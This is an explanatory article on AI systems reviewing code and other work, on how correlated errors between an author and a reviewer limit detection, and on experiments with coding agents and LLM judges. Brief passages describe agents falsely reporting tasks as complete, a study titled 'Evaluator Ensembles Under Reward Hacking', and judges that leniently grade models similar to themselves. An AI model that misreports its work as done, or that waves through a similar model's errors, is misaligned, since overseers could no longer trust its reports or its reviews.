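# AI as a reviewer alongside human teams, and the errors AI systems cannot detect in their own work

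## What it means to check work, and how a check can fail

To review finished work is to look for mistakes in it before other people rely on it. Programmers review each other's code, radiologists read the same X-ray images, and scientists referee each other's papers. AI systems now take part in all three. Since AI also produces a growing share of the work, an AI reviewer often judges the output of another AI system, or its own. How reliable its approval is depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the author's.

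One example is a change to Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the underlying model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it took each earlier step. When a user returns after a long break, the stored copy of the conversation has expired and the system must process the text again, which is expensive. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic therefore released a change that was meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it at every turn from then on. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repeated itself.

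The idea was sensible, and the change did remove old reasoning after an hour, as intended. But the change was faulty, and it still passed every check: several human and automated code reviews, tests of the separate parts and of the whole, and the staff's daily use of the product. The fault appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce in-house. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It does not say whether a person or a model wrote the change or its tests, so the error cannot be attributed to AI authorship.

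### Models, agents and pull requests

A large language model, such as Claude or GPT, is a program that its developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Any misconception it picks up in training carries over to every job. Within a job, it works from that training, the conversation so far, and any files it has opened. A new conversation usually starts with no memory of the last one.

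A coding agent is a language model that can also read and edit a project's files and run programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent interprets a specification, writes the code, writes and runs tests, repairs whatever fails, and declares the work ready when every check it can see succeeds. A test is a short program that runs the code on an input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects, so if the author expects the wrong answer, code that gives that answer will pass.

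Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on, and approve or reject before anyone merges it. AI systems now review pull requests too, alongside a colleague or in place of one.

### Why a second look counts as evidence

A second person's approval is evidence because that person might have objected. Hospitals try to preserve that possibility by having the second person work independently. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a pharmacist who recalculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order without knowing the pharmacist's result, and compares the two afterwards. Holding up a syringe and asking "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" makes the check less independent, because the person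 checking already knows what to find. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, in *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, sets the same condition for what it calls an independent second check.

ISMP also calculates that if one dose in ten is wrong and a second check catches 95% of errors, only one dose in 200 remains wrong. That is a large reduction for a few minutes' work, but it holds only if the 95% applies to the errors the first person makes. A nurse who catches nearly every error except the kind this pharmacist tends to make will do much worse.

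Breast screening has its own version, double reading, which the European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC) describes as two trained readers each examining the same mammogram, generally independently. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would bring back more healthy women for further examination, so the two readers may discuss disagreements, or a third reader may settle them. England's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, describes an optional setting, blind reading, that hides the first reader's outcome from the second.

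The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA, 2025) requires auditors to be independent in mind, which means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise judgement, and in appearance, as a reasonable outsider would see it. The code also describes a "self-review threat", the risk that an accountant may not properly evaluate an earlier judgement on which the present work relies, whether that judgement was the accountant's own or a colleague's in the same firm. By that standard, a second copy of a language model checking the first copy's work seems closer to a colleague from the same firm than to an outside auditor.

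A check is independent if the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error when the author has made it. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of mistake one time in ten. If the reviewer is independent of the author, they will also miss about one in ten of the author's mistakes of that kind. If both learned the job from the same faulty manual, the reviewer is more likely to miss the author's mistakes, because the manual may have misled them both.

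A reviewer can be independent of the author and still be bad at finding errors. For example, someone who approves or rejects every change by tossing a coin is fully independent but useless as a reviewer. A reviewer who shares some of the author's habits may still catch many errors.

Separating the checker from the builder does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Sion and April adapt the distinction between technical, managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, to coding agents. The checking agent should not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests; the builder's system should not start, configure or stop it; and its objective should not reward it for letting the builder succeed. A team can arrange all of that, but whether the two agents then make different mistakes still has to be measured. If they make the same mistake, nothing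 in the review will reveal it. As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, agreement between two models raises no flag and looks the same whether both are right or both have accepted the same false claim. How often such a shared error occurs depends on each reviewer's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

### Four arrangements

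In the simplest arrangement, AI reviews human work. A programmer writes a pull request and a model comments on it, or a scientist submits a paper and a model looks for faults. The person and the model learned in very different ways, which is some reason to hope they make different mistakes, though the model learned largely from what people wrote.

In self-review, a model reviews its own work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes two versions of this. In the same conversation, the model's context still includes the reasoning that led to its answer, including any wrong turn. In a new conversation, the model receives the work without that history, but its training is unchanged. Similarly, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service allows staff who work alone to separate their two checks of the same medicine, although they remember the first check, unlike a model in a new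 conversation.

Cross-model review gives the work to a different model, typically from another developer, on the idea that models trained differently will miss different errors. Song notes that changing the model does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. The new model may also be a better or worse reviewer, so an improvement after the switch need not come from independence.

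People and AI can also review the same work. A radiologist and a program may each read a mammogram before anyone combines their findings, or the radiologist may see the program's findings first. The goal is complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This isn't guaranteed, because someone still has to decide which finding to accept when they disagree.

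Anyone setting up a review must separately decide what the reviewer will see. A reviewer who receives only the finished code, without the original request, cannot adopt the author's account of the task, but may also not notice that a function the customer asked for is missing.

### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can make a false acceptance, which is accepting work that is wrong, or raise a false alarm, which is rejecting or flagging work that is correct. Research on agents has terms similar to false acceptance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" for an agent that reports a task complete when the state of the system indicates otherwise. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses "silent miss" for work that an agent submits as done although it fails tests the agent never saw.

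Suppose a reviewer examines 100 changes, of which 20 contain one error each. The counts are invented.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is wrong | 12 (errors found) | 8 (false acceptances) | 20 |
| Change is correct | 4 (false alarms) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real errors, 12 of 16, or 75%. Both figures are needed because a reviewer can get perfect recall by rejecting everything, or perfect precision by objecting only to a single glaring fault. A team that merges whatever this reviewer accepts will merge 84 changes, 8 of them wrong. The review roughly halves the error rate, from one in five to about one in ten, but the merged code is still far from clean.

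Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same reviewer checks a project where only 20 changes in 1,000 are wrong, it still finds 12 of them. But it also raises false alarms on 5% of the 980 correct changes, or 49, so its precision falls to about 20%. The reviewer is no worse than before, but about four in five of its objections are now false alarms that waste people's time.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing which errors the reviewer missed. Researchers can find out by planting errors in the work or holding back a set of tests. A software team that uses a review tool day to day can count the comments that proved useful, but it has no list of the errors the tool missed.

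### Why an error goes undetected

The subject here is unintentional error. A system that hides errors it has detected, or tampers with the tests, poses a different problem. A system that does neither can still approve its own faulty work, for three reasons that call for different remedies.

A reviewer may be able to recognise an error but not look for it. This happened at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, in February 2026. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, which quotes Moonwell's own report, a pull request that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author led the service to price a coin called cbETH at about $1.12 when it was worth roughly $2,200. The coin's price was 1.12 in ether, another cryptocurrency, and the code didn't multiply that by the price of ether in dollars. Loans against the coin suddenly looked unsecured, other parties took the borrowers' collateral, and Moonwell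 ended up with about $1.78 million in bad debt.

Rekt's *Moonwell* adds that GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, had left four comments on the change without noticing the fault, and that human reviewers had approved it. This is a weaker source because it appears on a site for anonymous authors. One test did examine the price, but it required only that the number be greater than zero. Protos quotes the software developer Mikko Ohtamaa, who observed that no test checked whether the price was sane and that Claude can write such tests itself. Comparing the figure with the market price would have revealed the fault immediately. Sion and April describe a general pattern in which a builder tests the behaviour it had in mind and leaves untested whatever it did not think of. An instruction to look in the right place may be enough to fix this, if somebody knows where that is.

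More checking does not help when a system tests the work against the same misunderstanding that produced it. For example, a shop might ask for free delivery on orders over €100, and an agent might take this to include orders of exactly €100. The agent writes the code accordingly, then writes a test that an order of exactly €100 is delivered free, and the test passes. More tests based on the same reading would pass too. Sion and April describe such code and tests as consistent with each other but jointly wrong. The misreading is a blind spot, a kind of error that a reviewer systematically misses, even when it looks again in the same way. A second agent might catch it, provided it does not pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, notes or tests. But if it is the same model, it may misread the request in the same way on its own. The sure way to catch the error is to ask the shop or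 run a test that the shop wrote. Both are outside checks, meaning evidence of correctness that does not depend on the reviewing model's judgement.

Sometimes an AI reviewer isn't shown the information it needs to find an error. The Claude Code bug arose from the interaction of several pieces of software. Anthropic later reran its AI review tool on the pull requests responsible, adding the other code repositories (the stores of project files) needed for full context. Claude Opus 4.7 then found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 still missed it. The missing files were probably part of the problem, but having them was not enough for every model. Anthropic reports no run of Opus 4.7 without those files, so it is unclear whether the newer model needed them to find the bug. The company has since moved to give its reviewer access to additional repositories.

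People have all three problems too. ISMP describes checkers who work from habit, or who stop looking once the first piece of information seems right. Someone who prepares a medicine and then checks it is likely to see what they expect. A nurse who has the order but not the patient's laboratory results cannot tell that the dose is wrong for that patient.

According to ISMP, a second person's check helps most with random slips, such as a miscalculation, because another person will rarely make the same one. It helps less when a badly designed label misled the first person, because the label can mislead the second person too. Checkers also defer to senior colleagues, trust the person whose work they are checking, or assume that somebody else will catch the mistake. When they check a machine's suggestion, they may accept it without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

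## The probability that two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, separately judge the same 1,000 false claims. A accepts 100 of them and B accepts 50. From these totals alone, the number that both accepted could be anywhere from 0 to 50. A team that investigates only disagreements will never look at those claims.

### The shared-error formula

The shared-error rate, the share of false claims that both reviewers accept, depends on each reviewer's error rate and on the correlation between their errors, as Gorbett and colleagues explain. Reviewer A accepts a share p₁ of false claims and reviewer B accepts a share p₂, where each share is one minus that reviewer's recall. Each reviewer scores 1 for accepting a false claim and 0 for rejecting it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept the claim, so the average product over all false claims is the shared-error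 rate.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is the shared-error rate minus p₁p₂. To get the correlation, ρ, divide the covariance by both standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives

shared-error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

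The term p₁p₂ is the probability that both reviewers miss the same error if their misses are independent. For A and B, it is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. The product of the two square roots is about 6.5%, so every 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points to the probability that both miss the error.

The error rates also limit the overlap, whatever the correlation. A and B cannot share more errors than the better reviewer makes, so the shared-error rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, the minimum is p₁ + p₂ − 1. Otherwise the minimum is zero. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

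| Overlap between A's and B's errors | ρ | Both accept the false claim | Share of B's errors that A exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Partly shared | 0.3 | about 2.5% | about half |
| Largest possible | about 0.69 | 5% | none |

A has a recall of 90% in every row, but in the last row it is useless as a check on B because A also misses everything that B gets wrong. B is still of some use as a check on A, since it rejects half of the claims that A wrongly accepts. The correlation cannot reach 1 here because A makes twice as many errors as B, so a ρ of 0.3 is more than two-fifths of the maximum.

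### Why reviewers who never communicate fail together

Two reviewers can share errors without sharing notes, training or an employer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why for programs that several teams write separately from one specification, so that the finished versions can vote on each output. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the job that would fail on input x. If two teams' programs are independent random draws from that population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

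P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. If the reviewers failed independently, the probability that both missed the same error would be (E[θ])². Since a variance is never negative, the actual probability is at least that high.

Suppose a program's probability of failure, θ, is 0.001 on the 90% of inputs that are easy and 0.1 on the 10% that are hard. An average program then fails on 1.09% of inputs. If two programs failed independently overall, they would fail together on about 119 inputs in a million, but E[θ²] gives about 1,001, or 8.4 times as many. Because 92% of failures happen on the hard inputs, an input on which one program has failed is probably hard, and the other program's chance of failing on it rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. The two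 programs still fail independently on any particular input, and the dependence comes from not knowing which kind of input will turn up.

The correlation in this example is only about 0.08. But when reviewers rarely miss errors, p₁p₂ is so small that even a slight correlation makes the probability of a shared miss much larger than p₁p₂.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs fail independently only if the chance of failure is the same for practically every input, which they think unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that failures are independent. For one hypothetical distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000, they calculate that a majority vote would need seventeen programs to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) also found correlated failures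 in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, where they ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence.

### Methods with different weaknesses

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to review, with θ as the chance that a checking method misses a particular fault. If someone applies the method twice, the faults that survive the first round are disproportionately the ones the method is likely to miss, so the second round finds fewer than it would if the rounds were independent.

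A different method may have different difficulties. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to allow for this. Each method gets its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases. It can be negative if each is strong where the other is weak, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose a different tenth of inputs is hard for the second method. Each method still fails 1.09% of the time, but both fail on only about 21 inputs in a million.

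Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance between separately written programs in a real application. The assumption looks easier to justify for different methods of finding faults, and the 2000 paper has some data from an earlier experiment. Computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Of the students, 27 checked the code and 36 tested what it did. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

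On average, a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. From the results for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimate that two separate rounds of checking would leave 24.4% of faults undetected, and two rounds of testing would leave 30.6%. One round of each would leave 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. These estimates are rough because the study used sixteen faults and student participants, and the covariance was negative for only one of the two programs. But combining the methods gave the lowest estimate for both programs, even though testing was the weaker method.

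### A more accurate reviewer or a more different one

A second reviewer's accuracy can matter more than their independence from the first. If reviewer A misses 10% of errors, a fully independent second reviewer who misses 20% leaves 2% undetected by both. A second reviewer who misses only 2% leaves at most 2% undetected, however strongly their misses correlate with A's, and about 1.5% if the correlation is ρ = 0.3.

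The same thing happens in the example with easy and hard inputs. After one program has failed, another from the same population fails 9.2% of the time. An unrelated program that fails on 20% of inputs, regardless of difficulty, would be a worse partner. Littlewood and colleagues make this point about development methods in their 2001 survey, and add that two individually inferior methods can still make the best pair if their weaknesses differ enough.

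A weak reviewer can be worth adding if they tend to miss different errors. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of errors. Adding a reviewer who also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.8 with A's, lowers the share that both miss only to 8.2%. Adding an independent reviewer who misses 30% lowers it to 3%. The weaker reviewer may also raise more false alarms, and the extra errors found will improve the work only if whoever settles the disagreements, often a person, can tell which reviewer is right.

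### When adding reviewers stops helping

Correlation also limits what a large panel can achieve. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, observed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. To find that number for k reviewers, suppose that they are equally accurate and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (k−1)ρ times what it would be for k independent reviewers. Matching it to the variance for a smaller independent panel gives

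effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to panels of language models.

| Reviewers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The effective number of reviewers never exceeds 1/ρ, however many join. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. Kohli's panel had an average correlation of 0.39, which limits it to about 2.6 effective votes, and going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 of an effective vote. The formula doesn't give a size at which to stop adding reviewers, but at correlations near 0.39 most of the benefit comes from the first few.

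The effective number describes how much the panel's average vote varies, not how often its decision is wrong. If three voters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent and 90% when they always vote alike. Under the model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which assumes a particular distribution of difficulty, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the majority's accuracy to about 92.7%, removing more than half the gain over a single voter.

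Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable. On an input that most programmers get wrong, a larger sample of programs is more likely to contain a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee give an invented case in which a majority vote of seven programs fails less often than a vote of five or nine.

With three or more reviewers, the pairwise correlations between their misses no longer determine how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose three reviewers examine four errors. In the first scenario, all three miss one error, and each reviewer also misses a different one of the remaining three. In the second, each pair of reviewers misses one error that the third reviewer catches, and all three catch the remaining error. In both scenarios, each reviewer misses two errors, each pair has exactly one miss in common, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But a quarter of the errors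 get past all three reviewers in the first scenario, and none do in the second.

The rate at which all reviewers miss the same error matters most, because no way of choosing among their verdicts can recover an error that none of them caught. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β and proves that no vote or other scheme that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen assumes that every model fails on some cases and that the models fail independently on the rest. If 2% of errors are invisible to everyone and each reviewer misses 10% of the others, one reviewer misses 11.8% of errors, two together miss 3.0%, and three miss 2.1%. A fourth reviewer adds very little, and no number of further reviewers of the same kind will bring the rate below 2%.

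These figures assume that one objection is enough to stop the work. That rule catches the most errors, but false alarms add up. If nine independent reviewers each object to 5% of correct changes, 37% of correct changes will receive at least one objection. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that the best number of approvals to require depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false alarm.

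They also let the correlation between reviewers differ for good and bad work. Suppose ten reviewers each approve 80% of good changes, independently of one another, so all ten approve about 11% of them. Suppose also that 20% of bad changes fool all ten reviewers and the rest fool none. Unanimous approval is then a worse sign than approval by eight out of ten, which only good changes receive.

### What agreement reveals without the right answers

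The calculations so far require a list of which claims are false, which nobody has in everyday use. Disagreement between reviewers still gives some information. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two judges who disagree cannot both be entirely correct. If A and B give opposite verdicts on eight changes out of 100, they have made at least eight mistakes between them, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 4% of the changes.

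Agreement between judges is harder to interpret because they may share the same error. If every judge scores a piece of work too highly by the same amount, the differences between their scores don't change, and averaging doesn't remove the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that identifying such an error from the scores requires further assumptions or an outside reference.

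Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without doing the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is called the consistency floor because the true shared-error rate cannot be lower.

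In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The shared-error rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", as they would if sixty-one really were larger, so their answers are consistent.

No analysis of the verdicts alone can identify those four shared errors. Swapping the labels that mark which claim in a pair is true would turn an agreed error into an agreed right answer without changing either model's responses. The upper limit is also of little help, because if the models agree on the true claim in the remaining 90 pairs, their answers are compatible with any shared-error rate from 6% to 100%.

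A low floor does not show that the model and its partner share few false beliefs. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently will remove the contradictions and push the floor towards zero, even if the two still share the same false beliefs. The method also depends on someone correctly constructing pairs of claims in which exactly one is true.

### Judging a claim and reviewing an author's work

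Gorbett and colleagues study two models that judge the same fixed claims, and caution that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges what another has written. Written work contains the errors that seemed right to its author, and often an argument for them. A reviewer with similar habits may find those errors just as convincing.

Two judges can each be right or wrong about any claim, so ρ can be calculated by counting all four combinations. But a reviewer can miss an error only where the author has made one, so the share of all work that is both wrong and accepted is the author's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on that author's errors. In ISMP's example, where one dose in ten is wrong, a checker who misses half of this particular pharmacist's errors leaves one dose in 20 wrong, rather than one in 200.

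One can test whether a reviewer is independent of an author by comparing the reviewer's recall on that author's errors with its recall on other authors' errors. The two sets of errors need to be equally hard to spot, or the comparison will mislead. A very good author makes few mistakes, but those are likely to be hard for anyone to spot, so a reviewer can miss most of them without sharing any of the author's habits.

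## Measurements of whether separate models and programs fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Their theory does not give the size of the effect, which depends on the task and on who writes the programs. To measure it, researchers need cases with known answers so they can count every joint failure.

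### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method's assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently.

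Ron and colleagues, who repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment forty years later, describe its design. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program receives the positions of points on a radar screen and decides whether to authorise a missile launch. To decide, it checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

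Knight and Leveson found that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and allow for dependent errors when they estimate its reliability. After some of the method's supporters objected, the two researchers wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their hypothesis concerned only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting among the programs' outputs might still be worthwhile when failures overlap.

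### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original 1986 specification to 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The agents also received 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use.

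The 200-test screen removed 21 of the 69 configurations. Twelve never produced a program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. The remaining 48 programs ran on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 27 never failed, 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs each, and one failed on 10,469, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate has roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests.

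Independence predicts about 115 joint failures, but 429 occurred. Most of the predicted failures involve the one very bad program, which fails so often that its failures sometimes coincide with those of the others by chance. The excess is clearer within each language. Independence predicts about three joint failures among the Pascal programs, five among the Rust programs and 24 among the Python programs, but Ron and colleagues counted 419 in each language. The counts are the same because programs in all three languages contain the same mistake.

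The mistake concerns two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points (the minimum enclosing circle). Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with three acute angles, the two circles are the same. If one angle is obtuse, the circumcircle is larger. For example, take two points that are 2 units apart and a third that lies 0.1 units above the midpoint between them. A circle of radius 1 contains all three, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake will report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

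Ron and colleagues class this as an ordinary implementation error. In conditions 3 and 10, however, the specification itself is ambiguous. Both conditions concern the angle formed by three points, and the specification leaves open whether to measure the interior angle, which is at most 180°, or the angle that completes the full turn. In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same result. But the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough relative to their size, so the methods can disagree when an angle is extremely near the threshold. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and were therefore counted as failing. It is debatable whether these are errors, and a reviewer with only the specification could not settle the question without asking whoever wrote it.

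Ron and colleagues then formed every possible team of three programs and took a majority vote within each.

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 48 | 17,296 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the mean number of failures by two-thirds, but much of that gain comes from outvoting a single program. That program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. A three-program vote works well against such a program because the other two rarely fail on the same inputs.

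Majority voting among three programs cannot correct a mistake that two of them share. The published totals match a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, while two others fail together on another ten. About 31% of the possible trios contain at least two of those 18 programs, and each such trio fails on all 419 inputs. Since 31% of 419 is about 131, these shared failures account for nearly all of the mean number of failures that remain after voting.

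A trio was still safer than a program picked at random. But none of the Codex programs that passed the screen failed on any input, so a team that had used Codex would not have needed a vote, though the team could not have known this without the reference program.

The experiment covers one specification, and each configuration wrote only one program, so another run would give different counts. It also tests writing code, not reviewing it. No agent that had used the wrong circle was asked to inspect another agent's code. Such an agent might have missed the same mistake, or noticed it when it had only three lines of geometry to check.

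### Twelve models on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 short programming-contest problems instead of one long task. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. For each problem, twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as a software team would reject code that plainly doesn't work.

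They then compared pairs of the remaining faulty programs. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. The chance calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess probably comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Analysing edge cases separately removes only some of this effect. Whatever its cause, the overlap makes a vote among programs less reliable.

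The average program was fully correct 88% of the time. A majority vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues estimate that the gain would have been more than twice as large if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the gain was only about a quarter of what independence would allow. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages, and a prompt asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, slightly below the 98% that GPT-OSS reached alone.

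The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, many programs counted through a long series of steps where a direct calculation was possible, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four of the models wrote most of these programs. In another problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how much reasoning two programs have in common. A reviewer who shares the author's misconception may accept the code even if the reviewer's own program would have failed on different inputs.

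### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice answers are much easier to compare than programs, and public leaderboards have already collected them for hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two of these collections in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Helm covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the collection from the company HuggingFace covers 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

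Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered incorrectly would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which have ten options, chance agreement would be about 13%, and the average was 42%. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. This therefore suggests that using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors.

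These figures cannot be used directly in the shared-error formula, because they describe what two models do once both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. More importantly, answering a question is a different task from reviewing an answer. A model that would choose the wrong option by itself might reject it after reading someone else's poor argument for it, and a good argument might lead the model to accept an answer it would never have chosen.

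Kim and colleagues took a step towards studying review by marking each model's answers against those of another model, the judge. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because any wrong answer they shared with the judge counted as right. It also made models that were more accurate than the judge look worse than they were. However, the judge never read the answers being marked.

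Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words. Nine models then judged each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The judges graded models more leniently when those models' multiple-choice answers resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, where the right answers are known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

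An accurate judge would probably resemble accurate models and also give them high marks, so Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis while holding accuracy constant. The link between similarity and marks weakened but remained, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. Of these measurements, this one is the closest to a review, and it suggests that similar models accept each other's mistakes. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing how good it is.

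Two models can also give the same answer and both be marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's entries as possibly mistaken, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The errors of two different models had a correlation of about 0.65, meaning that both tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

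The estimation study also separates the random variation in a model's answers to the same question from the model's typical error. Averaging one model's repeated answers removes only the random variation. If different models' errors were independent, averaging the answers of about 15 models would also cut the typical error almost fourfold. On three of the study's four sets of questions, the typical error hardly fell.

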